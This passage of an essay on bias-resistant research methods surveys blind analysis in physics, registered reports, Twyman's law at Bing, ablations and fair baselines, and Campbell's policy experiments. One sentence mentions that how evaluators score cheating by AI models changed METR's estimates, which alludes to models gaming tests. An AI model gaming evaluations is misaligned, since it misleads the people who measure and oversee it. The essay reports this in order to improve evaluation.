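The physicist Frank Dunnington used an early form of blind analysis in 1933 to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. According to Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Dunnington asked his machinist to choose an angle of about 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish.

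Physicists now often hide the answer by adding a secret number, called an offset. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a simple procedure at a Japanese laboratory, where a team is looking for the microwave frequency at which certain exotic atoms change state:

1. A program draws a random offset of up to 8 kilohertz in either direction and encrypts it.
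2. Whenever the team enters a frequency, the program adds the offset before setting the microwave generator. The generator's display stays hidden.
3. After the last measurement, the team gives the encrypted offset to someone outside the collaboration.
4. When the analysis is complete, the team gets the offset back, decrypts it and corrects the result.

Suppose the hidden offset is +3 kilohertz and the atoms respond at 500 kilohertz above some reference point. The team sees the response when it enters 497. If theory predicts 500, the team can't tell that its result matches. If it then finds an error worth 1 kilohertz, it sees 497 become 498 but doesn't know whether the true answer has moved towards the prediction or away from it. The team therefore can't stop looking for errors just because the result agrees with theory.

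KTeV, an American experiment on particles called kaons, also hid the direction in which corrections moved the result. Its program displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

and chose both the sign and the constant C at random. The physicist Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, points out that KTeV had to reveal the sign early because the team couldn't fully assess its errors without it.

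Large collaborations can hide the answer from their own members twice. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The clock that timed its detectors ran at a secret frequency slightly below its nominal 40 megahertz (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*). The range of possible frequencies was 50 parts per million wide, almost 400 times the final uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true frequency, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022).

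Five teams analysed the data, each with its own secret offset, so no team could steer towards another's answer. Once they had all finished, they switched to a shared secret offset and compared results. For the experiment's first result, the collaboration removed the last offsets only after its final decision to publish, as *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes.

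Golub thinks such precautions are excessive. Accepted values of physical constants have sometimes jumped, but the jumps he discusses coincided with much better techniques, so they don't establish that earlier experimenters were biased. Hiding data can also make real errors harder to find. The evidence for bias is suggestive at best. Roodman cites a set of particle lifetime measurements whose close agreement would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes a group that claimed to have found free quarks. After the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, the group published no more such results, though it could have had other reasons to stop.

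Even if the bias is rare, a secret offset is a reasonable precaution when the answer is a single number. Blinding a search for an unknown particle is harder, because nobody knows which part of the data to hide.

Researchers also disagree about what to do if they find a mistake after seeing the result. On the strict view in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), an analysis is fully blind only if nothing changes afterwards. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, who wrote a 2015 essay in Nature with the physicist Saul Perlmutter calling for wider use of blind analysis, is less strict. He told Stanford News (2015) that researchers can do further analysis but must label it "post-blind", which makes it less credible.

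Organisations outside physics could use the same method. *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on psychology experiments, says that blinding needs at least two people, a data manager who blinds the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. In a hospital trust, the data manager could swap the labels on some wards, so that the analyst decides which patients to exclude without knowing which wards had the new programme.

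People setting up a blind check can easily reveal the answer by accident. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports an attempt to have an automated reviewer check a result without knowing what it was. The instructions withheld every figure but listed two files that contained them. The reviewer raised six substantive points that six earlier rounds had missed, but this was a single uncontrolled case, so it isn't evidence that withholding the figures helped.

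### Accepting papers before the results exist

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting or analysing the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper, but a journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull. A registered report removes that risk. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that reviewers assess the question and the method before the data are collected. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's permission. Authors can add unplanned analyses after they see the data.

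Registered reports lower the reward for a false gain (B in the inequality) because a paper that finds no effect also counts as a publication. Authors might still prefer an exciting result for the attention it brings, but they no longer need one to be published. At Cortex, which introduced the format in 2013, editors rejected 10% of registered reports at the first stage and none at the second, compared with about 90% of ordinary papers, according to *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*.

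*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Researchers might choose a registered report for a risky idea, or to repeat a finding they doubt, and keep their safer ideas for ordinary papers. This could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. If studies detect a real effect 80% of the time, which is generous for psychology, only 80% would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96% honestly, researchers would need to be right almost every time and run unusually powerful studies. The rest of the gap probably comes from unpublished failures and flexible analysis.

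An older comparison addresses the objection more directly, because both groups of papers studied claims of extrasensory perception or of moving objects with the mind. *Registered reports* puts the share of statistical tests that were significant at 28.4% in ordinary papers and 8.4% in registered ones. Chance alone would produce about 5%, which is within the margin of error of the 8.4% figure. Differences in topic did not explain the gap, although nobody assigned authors to a format at random.

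*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* cites a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty. The sample of registered reports is too small to rule out that the stricter format makes research duller.

### Departures from the plan

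Ordinary preregistration depends on someone comparing the plan with the paper. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, did this for 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. Most departures concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding participants or the statistical analysis, and choices about these can produce false positives.

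Departing from the plan can be honest. If half the participants misunderstand a question, it would be foolish to analyse their answers as planned. But a vague plan can be as bad as a broken one, because nobody can tell whether the researchers followed it. For example, "we will exclude outliers" allows almost any exclusion, unlike a specific rule such as "we will exclude anyone who finishes in under two minutes".

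Blind analysis deals with some of these surprises by letting analysts examine altered data before they commit to an analysis. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023) reports an experiment in which 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. The organisers had 61 teams preregister their analysis and 59 plan it on an altered version of the data. The teams with altered data departed from their plans less often and in fewer ways, and both methods took about the same time. The teams had no stake in a particular answer comparable to a manager's bonus, so the experiment tests how practical the methods are more than how well they resist self-interest.

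### Surprising gains at Bing

A company that runs thousands of experiments a year can't investigate every good result, but it can decide beforehand which ones to investigate. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) relies on Twyman's law, the rule that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong".

Their example concerns sessions per user, which measures how often people return to Bing. Suppose that the effects of experiments on this metric follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%, and that one experiment shows a gain of 2%. That is 2 / 0.25, or eight, standard deviations from the centre, and a value that extreme would occur about once in 10¹⁵ experiments. If even one experiment in a million had a fault that could produce such a figure, a fault would be about a billion times more likely than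 a real gain. Kohavi and colleagues therefore look for a bug before treating the gain as real.

The bell curve overstates the case, because large real effects are probably more common than it predicts. But if one experiment in 10,000 really raised sessions by 2%, and one in 100 had a fault that made it appear to, a 2% rise would still be 100 times as likely to come from a fault as from a real effect.

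Applying Twyman's law exposed an error at MSN, Microsoft's web portal, where a new feature for suggesting searches seemed to send far more searches to Bing. The new code was issuing two searches whenever a user picked a suggestion, and the user saw only one of them. For months in 2013, several Bing teams reported steady improvements, but much of the gain came from a new delivery network that lost fewer records of clicks.

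Some surprising gains are real. When Bing slightly changed the colours of its text, the first experiment suggested that the change was worth over $10 million a year. The team repeated the experiment with 32 million users, and the result held.

Repeating an experiment protects against luck. If π is the chance that an idea works before the test, a real effect shows up 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, then

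chance that a significant gain is real = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π))

Kohavi and colleagues estimate that about one experiment in 500 produces a breakthrough. At that rate, an apparent breakthrough has only a 3% chance of being real after one significant result. If the experiment is repeated and each answer is fed back into the formula, the chance rises to 34% after a second significant result and 89% after a third. But repetition doesn't protect against bugs, because the MSN code would have doubled the searches every time.

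A company can find some faults before there is any gain to protect by running an A/A test, in which it splits its users into two groups and shows both the same version. About 5 in 100 such tests should find a significant difference by chance. If 20 do, the company is assigning users or counting their actions incorrectly. Douglas Galbi, commenting on the 2012 paper by Kohavi and colleagues, advises people who can't understand their A/A results not to bother comparing different versions. But an A/A test would not have caught the MSN bug, because the fault was in the new version.

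Small false gains also go unchecked under Twyman's law because they don't surprise anyone. Guardrail metrics can catch some of them. A guardrail metric is a second measure that must not worsen for a rise in the first to count as success. For example, Bing could use sessions per user as a guardrail by launching changes that raise revenue only if sessions per user don't fall.

A rule that forbids a statistically significant fall in sessions per user can miss a real fall. If a change drives users away but the experiment has only a 20% chance of detecting it, the rule will let the change through four times in five. A better rule requires evidence that any fall is smaller than an agreed limit, such as 0.2%. This requires more data, because sessions per user is hard to measure precisely even with Bing's traffic, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to raise the limit. The team should therefore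 agree on the limit before the experiment starts.

### Ablations, fair baselines and fresh tests

LinkedIn once launched a new search page with many changes at once, and several important metrics fell sharply. Kohavi and colleagues describe how the company restored one feature at a time to find the cause. It found that the main change, a single search box for people, jobs and companies, was good for users and that other changes had caused the drop. The process was slow, and LinkedIn would have had much less reason to do it if the metrics had gone up.

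Machine-learning researchers are tempted not to ask why when a new model scores well. An ablation, which removes one component at a time, works best if they list the components before they see the score.

Removing components one at a time can still mislead. Suppose a model scores 60 without components A and B, and 65 with either or both. Removing either one from the full model leaves the score at 65, so both look useless, although removing both lowers it to 60. Testing all four combinations avoids this mistake, but ten components have 1,024 combinations, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

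The old method, or baseline, also needs as much tuning as the new one. Suppose two methods are equally good and each trial score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 20 trials will be about 1.9 points too high, and the best of 2 about 0.6. A researcher who gives the new method 20 trials and the old one 2 will, on average, find an improvement of 1.3 points that doesn't exist. Agreeing beforehand to give both methods the same number of trials removes this advantage. Evaluators can also decide in advance how to score cheating, a choice that made a large difference to METR's estimates.

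Test questions written after a model's training ended help to show whether it has memorised older ones. The 2025 mathematics competition served this purpose in the experiments on random rewards.

A lower score on a fresh test doesn't prove memorisation, because the new questions may be harder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two image tests by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But models that had done better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones, and the researchers concluded that slightly harder images were a more likely cause of the drop than years of tuning to the old tests. A new test also stops being a fresh check once developers start using it to choose between models.

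### Naming the next policy in advance

Campbell suggested that politicians argue that a problem is serious, introduce Policy A as an experiment, and say at the outset that they will switch to Policy B if there is no significant improvement after five years. Their job would be to keep working on the problem until something succeeded, so a bad result for Policy A wouldn't end their careers.

This works like the payment for admitting a false gain in the original example, which had to exceed three-quarters of the reward to make asking worthwhile. A politician with a respectable Policy B might keep that much, but not after telling voters that Policy A is the only answer.

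Campbell also wanted researchers to evaluate policies rather than individual administrators, because administrators who feel threatened will sabotage the measurements. He based this on recurring stories of officials who tried to suppress unwelcome findings. Evaluating only policies makes incompetent or dishonest officials harder to identify, which would have been a serious drawback in Atlanta.

He recommended that officials who want to know whether a programme works tackle long-standing problems instead of reacting to a single bad year. If past figures suggest that the bad year was mostly chance, they should wait a year or two before starting, so that regression to the mean affects the result less. This advice is statistically sound but politically difficult, since Governor Ribicoff could hardly have told Connecticut to wait two years after a record number of road deaths.

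Campbell proposed this remedy but did not test it. Five years is longer than many politicians stay in office, so the person who names Policy B may not be there to introduce it. Opponents can also present an honest experiment as a lack of conviction. And "significant improvement" needs a definition at the start, or the sponsor of Policy A can later choose one that the policy meets.

### What one person can do

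A person can write down what would show that a gain was false before the result is known, without anyone's permission. Suppose the manager of a call centre introduces a new script and hopes that complaints will fall. Complaints might also fall because customers can no longer find the complaints form. The manager could write in advance that, if this happens, more people will complain by email, and set 1 June as the date to count those emails. The manager should also write down what increase would be a warning sign, such as 20 more emails a week, because almost any count can look acceptable afterwards.

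If the number has already risen, the manager can list the checks they would have made after an equally large fall and run them. This is less reliable than choosing the checks in advance, since a manager who is pleased with the rise may think of fewer of them. A colleague who hasn't seen the figures could write the list instead.

Private notes are easy to lose or reinterpret, so it helps to give a dated copy to somebody who will ask about it. The person who runs the check also needs the freedom to act on what it shows, which the internal auditors at Barings lacked. A plan is stronger if it specifies who will investigate, by what date, and what will stop in the meantime. Bing, for example, could hold back a change with a suspiciously large gain until an analyst from another team had explained it.
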